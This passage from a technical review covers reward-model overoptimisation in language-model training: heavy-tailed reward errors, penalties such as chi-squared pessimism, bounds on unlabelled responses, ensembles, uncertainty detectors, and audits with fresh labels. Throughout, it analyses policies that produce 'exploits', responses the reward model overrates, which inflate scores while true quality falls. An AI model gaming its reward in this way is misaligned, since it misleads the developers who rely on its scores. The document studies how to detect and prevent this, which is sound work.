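No error in the example exceeds 0.85. If errors have no upper limit, the KL bound can fail entirely. It fails for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, because their exponential moment is infinite for every λ. A tighter inequality would not fix this, since Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

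Suppose a new policy raises the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t. The mean score rises by about c or more, because each of those responses scores at least t. The KL divergence from the old policy is roughly (c/t) · log[(c/t) / old probability]. If the old probability was 1/t², which is a heavy tail, then with c = 10 and t = one million, the mean rises by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The same increase would require about 10 nats if the old probability were e^(−t), which is a light tail.

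If the heavy tail comes from error rather than quality, the score can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Almost every response in their construction is unchanged, so users would notice little, but the developer would see an enormous improvement that does not exist. Kwa and colleagues caution that other kinds of policy also score well, and that training may not produce one of these. Limiting the range of the reward rules such policies out.

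A policy can still do badly when the reward model's errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed, the true reward has no maximum, and the two are independent. They add that independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the running example, where the errors are bounded but all fall on poor answers. Gui and colleagues give a similar example for best-of-N, in which errors are normally distributed with the widest spread on the worst responses, and a large enough N does worse than picking at random. When errors are independent of a bounded true reward, they find that the outcome as N grows depends on the tails of the error. Normal errors let best-of-N approach the best possible reward, somewhat heavier exponential tails make it plateau, and heavy tails bring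 it back to the reference policy's average.

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses by a chat model looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether its scores on random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with the highest possible scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy a KL divergence of 13 nats from its starting point and raised the mean score by only about 0.02. The theorem about lost quality is about the tail of the errors rather than the scores, and measuring that tail would have required labels on the most extreme responses.

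In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with raw token sequences, the upper tail of its scores became heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's rating of the decoded text first rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, since the reward model never saw the prompt. Still, a tail that looks light on reference responses may not look light once a policy has searched for unusually high scores.

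### Penalising large density ratios

The KL penalty is weak here because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and a logarithm grows slowly. A chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself. Huang and colleagues use one in their alternative to best-of-N, which they call inference-time pessimism. The policy they aim for is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (score − threshold)/β},

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the threshold makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N reference responses, uses them to find the threshold, and then accepts or rejects each response with a probability proportional to its weight. A response's weight grows in proportion to its score above the threshold, whereas a KL penalty makes it grow exponentially. In best-of-N, a single number controls both the amount of computation and the strength of optimisation. Here β controls the optimisation,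 so extra draws cannot push the policy past a fixed limit.

The difference is easy to see in the example. The table gives each method the setting that maximises its true reward.

| Method | Best setting | Exploits | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | τ ≈ 0.07 | 11% | 0.66 |
| Best-of-N | N ≈ 61 | 5.9% | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β ≈ 0.015 | 2.9% | 0.78 |
| Quantilizer | q ≈ 0.051 | 2.0% | 0.79 |

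In the example, an exploit scores only 0.15 more than a strong response. Its density ratio is about eight times the strong response's under the KL penalty, 1.5 times under the chi-squared penalty, and no larger under the quantilizer. The quantilizer does best partly because the example has a convenient gap between strong and ordinary responses. With enough optimization, all four methods return only exploits, and finding the best setting requires knowing the true rewards.

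Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can do much better in the worst case. For any method that relies on an imperfect reward model, some true reward is consistent with the given mean squared error and leaves a regret of at least

¼ · √(C* · mean squared error under the reference policy).

If the comparison policy always gives strong responses, C* is 20 and this minimum is 0.03. The paper's method matches the bound up to a constant factor when β is √(mean squared error / C*). In the example, β is then 0.006 and the resulting policy has a true reward of 0.77. But an evaluator whose log contains no exploits would measure a mean squared error of zero, set β to zero, and get a policy that returns only exploits.

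With the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on grade-school mathematics, pessimism raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5%, whereas best-of-N had lowered it. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did better than pessimism for all four language models, though sometimes only slightly. The comparison favoured pessimism, because Huang and colleagues reported results for its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With N tuned as well, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong tasks suit best-of-N, because in their theory it is near-optimal when the ideal policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers.

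In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the degree of caution for each prompt according to the shape of the top of the score distribution. The method needs no labels, and they report gains over fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But score shapes alone may not reveal reward error, since an exploit and an excellent answer can have the same score. Gui and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the spread of top scores, predicted best-of-N's failures no better than chance, although they could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

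Zhang and colleagues used similar penalties during training, based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence at order 1 and the logarithm of the coverage coefficient at order 2. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, which preserves every ranking. With a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the policy rose and then collapsed. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, the rating rose and mostly levelled off. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so some of the stability may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

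### When nobody knows where the data came from

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the chi-squared idea to training on preference pairs. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits the policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. The policy's own density ratios serve as the reward. Ordinary DPO has a guarantee only if the data cover every policy that training might produce, whereas the chi-squared version needs the data to cover only the good policy used for comparison. In the running example, the coverage coefficient is 1,000 for a policy that always gives exploits and 20 for one that always gives strong responses, so the chi-squared version's requirement is 50 times weaker.

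The guarantee assumes that the preference data came from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption, which matters because many public datasets pool responses from several models, some of them proprietary. The method splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. To answer a prompt, it adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns. A single mislabelled pair that favours an exploit can affect only the policy trained on it. The other policies would normally keep the exploit near its original probability, so the minimum would stay near that level too.

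They prove that with n labelled pairs, the regret shrinks in proportion to √(C*/n), where C* now compares the good policy with the unknown source of the data. But the proof treats every response as unrelated to the others, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses. The number of policies required also grows with it, though only logarithmically. For 500-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula gives roughly 38,000 policies, whereas two or three worked well in the experiments.

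Those experiments used a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while the new method improved and levelled off. At its best point, the new method beat the starting model in 76% of comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 71% and 83% for the chi-squared method. The theorem cannot explain this success, because it requires thousands of times more policies than the experiments used. Neural networks also generalise from one response to another, so policies trained on different subsets may make the same mistake about responses that appear in none of the subsets. Taking the minimum would not protect against such a mistake.

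## What can be said about responses that nobody has labelled?

An evaluator whose log contains no exploits can still bound how much they contribute to the mean reward error. In the running example, true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an exploit scores 0.95, so the reward model's error on an exploit is between −0.05 and 0.95. Exploits make up 40% of the optimised policy's responses, so they contribute between −0.02 and 0.38 to the mean error. The labels show no error on ordinary and strong responses, so the same bounds apply to the mean error over all responses. Its true value is 0.34, near the upper bound.

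Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds. They are an example of partial identification, which means reporting a range when the data cannot determine a single number. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) uses weighting to estimate the part of the new policy's average that the log covers, and bounds the part that it doesn't cover. If uncovered responses make up a share u of the policy's output and have a mean score s, they contribute between u(s − 1) and us to the mean reward error.

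The width of this interval is u whatever the scores are, so labelling more ordinary and strong responses would not narrow it. Optimisation pushes scores up, so s will usually be close to 1, and nearly all of the interval will then be on the side of overrating. This happens because a score near the maximum has little room to be too low, and it is not evidence that the reward model overrates these responses.

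The optimised policy's mean true reward is between 0.36 and 0.76. The reference policy's mean is 0.515, so the evaluator cannot tell whether training helped. If training had kept the same two-to-one mix of ordinary and strong responses but held exploits to 14% of the output, the new policy's mean would have been at least as high as the reference policy's, even if every exploit were worthless. The range is wider with comparison labels because 64% of the optimised policy's pairs contain at least one exploit, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly could be anywhere from 0 to 64%. The true figure is 48%.

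The evaluator can estimate u without labels by subtracting the log's average density ratio from 1. Sachdeva and colleagues prove a guarantee for this estimate, but it depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce. If that probability is 0.01, the formula requires about 7 million logged responses for the estimate to be within 0.05 of u with 95% confidence. The smallest probability is far lower when responses are whole paragraphs of text, which makes the guarantee useless for them.

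A developer who can run the optimised policy can count uncovered responses, but has to decide what counts as covered. Khan and colleagues bound only responses that the logging policy never gives, but a softmax gives every response some probability. One option is to set a cut-off on the density ratio. In the example, any cut-off between 4 and 400 would separate exploits from the rest, but real responses are unlikely to have such a clear gap.

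### Assuming that reward changes smoothly

To narrow the interval, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing rewards. Khan and colleagues mainly assume smoothness, which means that similar cases have similar expected rewards. For some constant L and some measure of distance d, any two cases a and b satisfy

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L · d(a, b).

Suppose the rewards of any two cases a and b differ by at most L · d(a, b), where d is the distance between them. The lower limit on the reward of an unlabelled case a is then the highest value of r(b) − L · d(a, b) among the labelled cases b, and the upper limit is the lowest value of r(b) + L · d(a, b). If the log is large, averaging these limits over the unlabelled cases gives the narrowest interval that the assumption allows. Unlabelled cases never tighten each other's limits, because by the triangle inequality the distance through an intermediate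 case is never shorter than the direct distance. The calculation therefore takes about n² steps for n cases, while a general-purpose solver could need n⁵.

Khan and colleagues measure distance between contexts and treat each action separately. A language model rarely gives exactly the same response to different prompts, so the natural adaptation is to measure distance between whole prompt-response pairs. Suppose that in the example this distance is 0.6 between ordinary and strong responses, 0.4 between exploits and ordinary responses, and 0.5 between exploits and strong responses.

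| L | Limits on an exploit's true reward | Interval for mean reward error | Contains 0.34? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.10 to 0.16 | No |
| 1.0 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.26 | No |
| 1.4 | 0.10 to 1 | −0.02 to 0.34 | Just |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | −0.02 to 0.38 | Yes |

The labelled responses are consistent with L = 0.5, since ordinary and strong responses differ by 0.3 in reward over a distance of 0.6. At that value the interval is narrow but wrong. The smallest constant that holds for all three kinds of response is 1.4, which makes the interval almost as wide as it would be with no assumption.

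Logged data can be used to check whether L is too small for the responses they cover, but passing the check is no evidence about other responses, where the reward could change faster. Khan and colleagues tried this check on a dataset of yeast proteins sorted into classes, with a logging policy that never chose classes to which it assigned low probability. When L was 2, the fitted rewards satisfied the smoothness condition in 99.5% of samples of size 5,000 but only 11% of samples of size 10,000. Values of 3 and above passed in every sample, and at the largest sample size the resulting intervals contained the right answer about 97% to 98% of the time.

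A reasonable constant L is hard to choose for text. If distance is the number of changed words, one wrong digit can turn a perfect answer into a worthless one, so L has to be at least 1 per word. The label on one response then places no limits on the value of any other. An evaluator could instead measure distance between embeddings, the vectors in which a language model represents text. But a reward model that scores exploits like excellent answers may well give them similar embeddings, and then the interval would be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

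The interval also becomes harder to estimate as the number of features grows. Khan and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the squared error in estimating its ends shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is now the number of features. At that rate, halving the squared error would take 32 times as many labels with 8 features, and about 10¹⁵¹ times as many with 1,000.

Khan and colleagues also consider monotonicity, the assumption that reward only rises, or only falls, along some ordering. This may be easier to defend when the evaluator suspects a particular fault. If the evaluator assumes that exaggeration never improves an answer, and that the exploits are exaggerated versions of ordinary answers, then an exploit is worth at most 0.5. The mean reward error must then be between 0.18 and 0.38, so the evaluator can detect a serious problem without any labelled exploits. The evaluator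 would have to justify the assumption from knowledge about writing, since the log contains no exploits to check it against.

### Removing the gap, filling it or limiting it

A developer can avoid a wide interval by changing the policy so that the old labels cover it. Sachdeva and colleagues study this as a way to train policies on incomplete logs. They set the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescale the others. In the example, the resulting policy gives two-thirds ordinary responses and one-third strong ones. Its mean true reward is 0.6, higher than that of either original policy, and its reward error is zero.

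That figure applies to the deployed system only if the developer deploys the filtered policy. The filter would have to compare each response with the reference policy before a user saw it, and would reject 40% of responses. Sachdeva and colleagues warn that after several rounds of training, the system may have to consult every earlier policy as well. Filtering performed poorly in their experiments, and they suspect that it often removed the best action.

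Another option is to keep the policy and fill in the missing rewards. The most cautious choice is to assume the lowest possible reward, which in the example gives a mean reward error of 0.38, the top of the Manski interval. Plain weighting always treats missing rewards as zero. It did much worse when Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], where zero is the best possible reward.

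The developer can also fill in the missing rewards with a fitted model, as in the direct method, but the estimate depends on the model's accuracy on the unlabelled responses. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained such models on fewer and fewer of the available features, the policies that relied on them got substantially worse.

Labels from related situations can also help. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses cases that share an earlier context, such as a patient's condition at a previous visit. The logging policy may never take an action in the current context but still take it in some of these cases, which makes their labels usable. The estimate is unbiased if the fitted model's error depends only on the action and the earlier context. This might help if the reference policy writes exploits for only some prompts, but not if it never writes them.

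Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to limit how often a policy may choose unsupported actions rather than ban them. If the limit is 14%, the Manski interval is at most 0.14 wide for rewards between 0 and 1. They tested the methods on image classification and credit-card fraud data, with logging policies that left out up to 81% of the actions in the image task. Policies trained under such a limit did well on both datasets, as did policies trained with the doubly robust estimator, though the latter depended on a good fitted model. These experiments measured the quality of the learned policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a given policy's reward can be estimated.

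### Disagreement between reward models

Most researchers working on language models try to recognise unreliable scores rather than bound the missing rewards. A common method is to train several reward models (an ensemble) on the same preference data with different random seeds, then measure how much their scores vary for each response. The variance works as an error estimate only if the models mostly make different mistakes.

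*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used ensembles to produce a more conservative score, either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a gold reward model as the true reward, neither method showed overoptimisation under best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

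Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Policies still learned to exploit some faults that every member shared. In the running example, suppose four reward models give an exploit scores of 0.93, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97. The standard deviation is only 0.016, but the average score is 0.85 too high. Taking the lowest score would still put the exploit well above a strong response.

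Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this failure by splitting each model's error into a shared part c and a separate part uⱼ. If these parts are independent and there are J models,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = [(J − 1)/J] · Var(u).

Disagreement between reward models does not measure the error they all share. Adding models to the average reduces the part of its error that differs from model to model, but leaves the shared part unchanged. The average can therefore be very inaccurate even when the models mostly agree, or accurate even when they disagree widely.

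Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other statistic computed from the scores can solve this problem. Given any true rewards that fit the scores, adding some amount to each response's reward and subtracting the same amount from every model's error on that response leaves the scores unchanged. Only outside evidence of quality can distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones.

Shared errors seem to be large in practice. Afrin and Shihab calculate how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, this number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). In their audit, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 1.8. However, the audit measured quality with another learned judge,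 and they show that random errors in such a judge look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble, so the true figure could be higher than 1.5.

A second test avoided that difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and ensembles of reward models chose among them. Choosing by the average score of five reward models gave 2.8 percentage points more correct answers than choosing by a single model's score, and the average overstated quality less. Penalising disagreement between the reward models did not detectably improve on the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

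Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on how much best-of-K can inflate the score. If the average score's error has variance v and light tails, the expected inflation is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For K = 32 this is 2.6 standard deviations. But v includes error that the reward models share, so it cannot be estimated from their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab tried to bound v using 80 pairs of answers to the mathematics problems, but the allowance for sampling error was about 36 times the typical estimate. They calculate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

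Older evidence also counts against treating uncertainty as error. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using it to choose which responses to label did no better than choosing at random.

### Unfamiliar features and unfamiliar words

A single reward model can also give a measure of uncertainty. Its last layer turns each response into a vector of features e, and the score is a weighted sum of these features. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute

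U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over the training responses.

Here b sets the confidence level, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. U is large when a response's features point in a direction that was rare in the training data. For example, suppose λ = 1 and all 1,000 training responses have features (1, 0). A new response with features (1, 0) has U = 0.03b, while one with features (0, 1) has U = b.

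Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward model's error is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide neural network, for which the true reward is approximately a linear function of the features. They ignore the constant when comparing responses, so U ranks responses by how uncertain their scores are but does not give the size of the error. If an exploit has the same features as an excellent answer, U is the same for both, and the constant includes any error that arises because the features do not distinguish them.

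In their main test, they trained 7-billion-parameter policies on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, and compared the reward model's scores with those of a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. U grew as the gap between the two sets of scores grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models did not fix this. The results are encouraging because the responses were written during optimisation. But both U and the gap tended to grow as training went on, so the correlation may partly reflect how far the policy had moved instead of which responses had wrong scores.

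Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to avoid high uncertainty, this time with reward models fitted to human preferences. Their full method, AdvPO, assumes the least favourable last-layer weights that the data allow, and measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and human raters, AdvPO's summaries won against those of standard reinforcement learning 75% of the time and lost 18%. On dialogue, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20%. The remaining comparisons were ties. Part of the gain may have come from the reference responses, although AdvPO also beat a version of standard training that used them.

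Out-of-distribution detection looks for responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this token by token. They train the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict each next token in them. If any token in a new response has a predicted probability below 0.0001, the response counts as unsupported. In effect, the method assumes that the reward model can judge a response if every token in it is reasonably likely given the text before it.

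To test this, Dai and colleagues collected the responses written during three runs of reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. The reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 72% to 76% of supported pairs, about the same as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58% to 62% of unsupported pairs. This is fairly direct evidence that the detector tracks reward error on optimised responses. An evaluator might also use the share of unsupported responses to predict accuracy. If half were unsupported, the averages from these runs would suggest about 67%. But the three runs differed only in their random seeds, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages with other models.

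Length may account for some of the difference in accuracy. A longer response has more chances to contain an unlikely token. If such tokens made up 0.2% of normal text, 63% of normal 500-token responses would contain at least one. Responses in standard training grew close to the maximum length, and reward models often overrate long answers, so the detector may work partly by picking out long responses. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length would help settle this.

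The detector can also miss exploits made of familiar words. Suppose every exploit in the running example begins with the same word, and no other response does. The reference policy uses that word one time in a thousand, which is ten times the threshold, so the detector would probably accept it. An optimised policy could still choose the word 40% of the time. A 100-token response could have a probability of 0.001 at every step, or about 10⁻³⁰⁰ overall, and still count as supported.

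Dai and colleagues then used the detector in training by giving unsupported tokens a very low value. The gold reward kept rising with their method, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, eventually overoptimised. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, their final policy beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons, compared with 52% for an ensemble that used its members' lowest score and 47% for standard training. They note that unfamiliar prompts pose a further problem, because they may have no supported response.

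### Predicting the error or training it away

Uncertainty scores need some conversion before they can estimate the size of an error. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, fit one from logged labels. Their method, DataCOPE, trains several models that each predict a full distribution of possible rewards. It then splits the total uncertainty into two parts:

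model uncertainty = variance of the models' average predictions,

data uncertainty = average of the models' predicted variances.

More labels reduce model uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from variation in rewards that the logged information can't explain, so more informative features would reduce it more than extra labels would. Sun and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts errors on held-out logged data from the two uncertainties, then use it to predict errors on a new policy's actions.

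The regression's error estimate is valid only if the relationship between uncertainty and error in the log also holds for the new policy. In the running example, a log without exploits would contain no errors, so the regression would predict zero error everywhere. If the log contained other, milder errors, the regression would probably predict a large error for exploits only if the models disagreed about them. The method can still help compare two logs or find the prompts where an estimate is least reliable, because neither use needs the exact size of the errors. Sun and colleagues tested the method mainly on medical data and also applied it to reward models for language models.

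A developer could also try to reduce the error without new labels, rather than estimate it. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrain the reward model on the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. Their method, SAVE, adds an output that predicts the average score for each prompt. It drops responses that score close to this average, treats the rest as good if they score above it and bad if they score below it, and trains the reward model to push the two groups further apart. The method's theory assumes that optimising the policy exposes the reward model's mistakes, that the training loss responds to these mistakes, and that the KL penalty does not cancel the effect.

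Training the reward model on its own scores raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the updated reward model had a win rate of 33.9% on one chatbot benchmark, compared with 30.2% for a policy trained with the original. This kind of training may help where the reward model is already mostly right, by making its rankings more consistent.

The same procedure could make the reward model worse on exploits. In the running example, responses from the optimised policy score 0.74 on average and exploits score 0.95, so the method would label exploits as good and raise their scores relative to ordinary responses. The loss used to detect mistakes is computed from the reward model's own scores, so it can show that the model is inconsistent or unsure, but not that it is confidently wrong. The six benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so an average gain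 of 1.3 points is weak evidence about whether error on the policy's own responses rose or fell.

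## How much do fresh responses and a few new labels help?

A developer who can run the optimised policy can collect the responses that the old log lacks. In the running example, the average error on 100 labelled fresh responses estimates the mean reward error of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.042. Plain weighting would need about 67,000 old labels to match that precision. For comparisons, 100 fresh pairs estimate the share that the reward model ranks wrongly with a standard error of 5 percentage points, whereas the weighted estimate from 1,000 old pairs had a standard deviation of 56 points.

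### Missing labels instead of missing responses

Suppose the developer generates n responses from the optimised policy, scores them all, and picks m of them at random to label. Only the true rewards of the other n − m responses are unknown. The labelled responses already come from the optimised policy, so the estimate needs no density ratio, and it doesn't matter whether the reference policy would have written them. Landesberg and Narayan treat this as a missing-data problem. Their approach replaces the overlap requirement with two others. Every fresh response must have some chance of being labelled, and that chance must depend only on things the developer has recorded, such as the score. Picking at random satisfies both.

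The developer can also use the scores of the unlabelled responses. Let s be a response's score, r its true reward, and f(s) any prediction of the true reward from the score. The mean true reward is then estimated by

(1/n) Σ f(sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [rᵢ − f(sᵢ)],

where the first sum covers all n responses and the second only the m labelled ones. On average, the first term equals the optimised policy's mean of f, and the second equals its mean true reward minus its mean of f. The two means of f cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if f is a poor predictor, as long as f was not fitted to the same labels. This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1. Statisticians call the approach prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Subtracting the result from the mean score gives the mean reward error.

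If n is very large, nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the second term, whose variance is roughly that of r − f(s) divided by m. The scores therefore reduce the number of labels needed only if f predicts the true rewards of the new policy's responses.

The obvious choice, f(s) = s, uses the score as the prediction, but here it gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the scores of individual responses. With f(s) = s, the mean score cancels out of the estimated reward error, leaving the plain average of the labelled errors, which has a standard error of 0.042. Ignoring individual scores reduces the standard error to about 0.027, that of the mean true reward of 100 fresh responses, because the developer knows the mean score of 0.74 almost exactly. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can give wider intervals than the labels alone when the predictions are inaccurate.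 The remedy is to set f(s) = λs and choose λ to suit the data.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this to comparisons between two machine translation systems, so each score or label there is a difference between the two systems on the same input. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. If unlabelled responses far outnumber labelled ones, the best λ is the covariance between scores and labels divided by the variance of the scores, and the share of labels saved is the squared correlation. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the labels, as would −0.63, because λ can be negative.

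In the running example, the best λ is negative. The correlation between scores and true rewards is 0.92 on the reference policy's responses but −0.55 on the optimised policy's, where the highest scores go mostly to exploits. A developer who calculated the saving from the old log would expect to need 84% fewer labels. The actual saving is 30%, and the developer gets it only by choosing λ using fresh labels.

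| Data and method | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels, plain weighting | 1.07 | 289,000 |
| Fresh labels, λ = 1 | 0.042 | 430 |
| Fresh labels, curve fitted to an old log without exploits | 0.034 | 290 |
| Fresh labels alone, λ = 0 | 0.027 | 180 |
| Fresh labels, best λ (about −0.7) | 0.022 | 130 |

All four ways of using fresh labels are precise enough to answer the question that the Manski bounds left open. The optimised policy's mean true reward is 0.115 below the reference policy's, a difference of more than four standard errors with fresh labels alone.

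A curve could predict true reward better than a straight line. In the example, a curve through the three kinds of response would predict every true reward exactly. But Landesberg and Narayan's simpler method fits a curve that can never fall as the score rises. Fitted to the optimised policy's responses, that curve would be flat at 0.4, because exploits have the highest scores and the lowest rewards. Using the scores would then not reduce the number of labels needed. Landesberg and Narayan's preferred method first combines the score with other features, such as length, in a more flexible model that can capture a fall in reward as the score rises.

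### Intervals that allow for the curve

A developer who averages the predictions without the correction can get a narrow interval around the wrong number. *Prediction-Powered Inference* found that such intervals missed the true value in all of its applications. In Landesberg and Narayan's chatbot benchmark, 95% intervals based on uncalibrated scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

Even after the scores are calibrated, the intervals are too narrow if the developer treats the fitted curve as exact. For policies on which the calibration was valid, such intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and labels on 5% of them, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance. Landesberg and Narayan raised coverage to roughly 95% by adding the correction term and refitting the curve on many random resamples of the data.

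They also compute each labelled response's residual, r − f(s), from a curve fitted without that response or closely related responses. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that rotating the labels between fitting and checking gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting aside half of them for fitting.

### Auditing an old calibration

Fresh labels for every new policy cost money, so a developer may want to reuse a curve fitted to the reference policy's responses. The estimate is then unbiased only if the new policy's mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan propose a residual audit to test this. The developer labels about 50 to 200 responses from the new policy, averages their residuals, and runs a t-test. If the policy fails the test, they recommend recalibrating on its own responses or not reporting an absolute quality level.

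In their benchmark, the deliberately unhelpful policy failed the audit, with a mean residual of −0.31, and the other three new policies passed. The unhelpful policy still ranked last, so the error affected its absolute level but not the ranking. The audit works well on these cases, but the three passes provide little evidence about policies trained against the judge.

A second experiment used Python programming problems, with unit tests as labels and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two versions of GPT-4o with different prompts passed the audit. A deliberately buggy policy failed with a mean residual of −0.28, and GPT-4o-mini itself failed with −0.065 because, as the judge, it overrated its own code. For the two policies that passed, calibration with 97 labels reduced the error of the estimated pass rate from 0.048 to 0.033. But their true pass rates were within 0.2 percentage points of the original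 policy's, so reporting the original policy's average on 97 labels would have given nearly the same error, about 0.034 if the samples were independent.

In the running example, suppose the developer fits a non-decreasing curve to the log without exploits. The highest labelled score is 0.8, and the curve continues at that level, so it predicts a true reward of 0.8 for exploits. The developer then estimates a mean true reward of 0.68, when the actual mean is 0.40. An audit of 50 fresh responses would find a mean residual of about −0.28, nearly six standard errors below zero.

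Landesberg and Narayan also suggest a warning that needs no new labels. It flags a policy if more than 5% of its scores fall outside the labelled range and the fitted curve is flat at the edge. Here 40% of the scores fall outside the range. But if the log had contained a single exploit, its score of 0.95 would have extended the range and prevented the warning. The fitted curve would hardly have changed, because the one poor answer would have been pooled with about 50 strong ones, giving a prediction of 0.79.

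### What an average residual can hide

Scores can be wrong even when the mean residual is zero. Suppose the calibrated score is 0.7 too high on the 10% of a policy's responses that are exploits and 0.078 too low on the rest. The errors cancel, so the policy passes a check on the mean residual, and the estimate of its mean true reward is correct. But the reward model still scores exploits above other responses, so further training would produce more of them.

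Errors in a small subgroup can also go undetected. If exploits occur only on medical questions, and these are 2% of prompts, the mean residual is −0.014 even if every medical answer is an exploit. An audit of 200 responses would include about four medical ones. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge both problems and suggest separate tests for subgroups and for each tenth of the score range. Testing by score would catch the cancelling errors if the exploits had the highest scores, since nearly all the labels in the top tenth would have large negative residuals. It would not help detect the medical exploits if they were spread across the score range. Dividing the labels into more groups also leaves fewer in each.

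Passing a small audit is weak evidence. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of 0.056, but will usually miss a mean residual of 0.028. The developer should therefore report the interval for the mean residual, not just whether the policy passed.

### Measurements during training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used an answer key to track the reward's error on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's answers as the policy trained on mathematics problems. The reward was a much larger model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers had calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and left it fixed during training.

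As the first section described, the main reward's mean score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. The gap was 0.09 to 0.13 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The calibration error, which averages the absolute gap between score and accuracy over ten score bands, was 0.074 for the main reward and 0.141 for the other judge.

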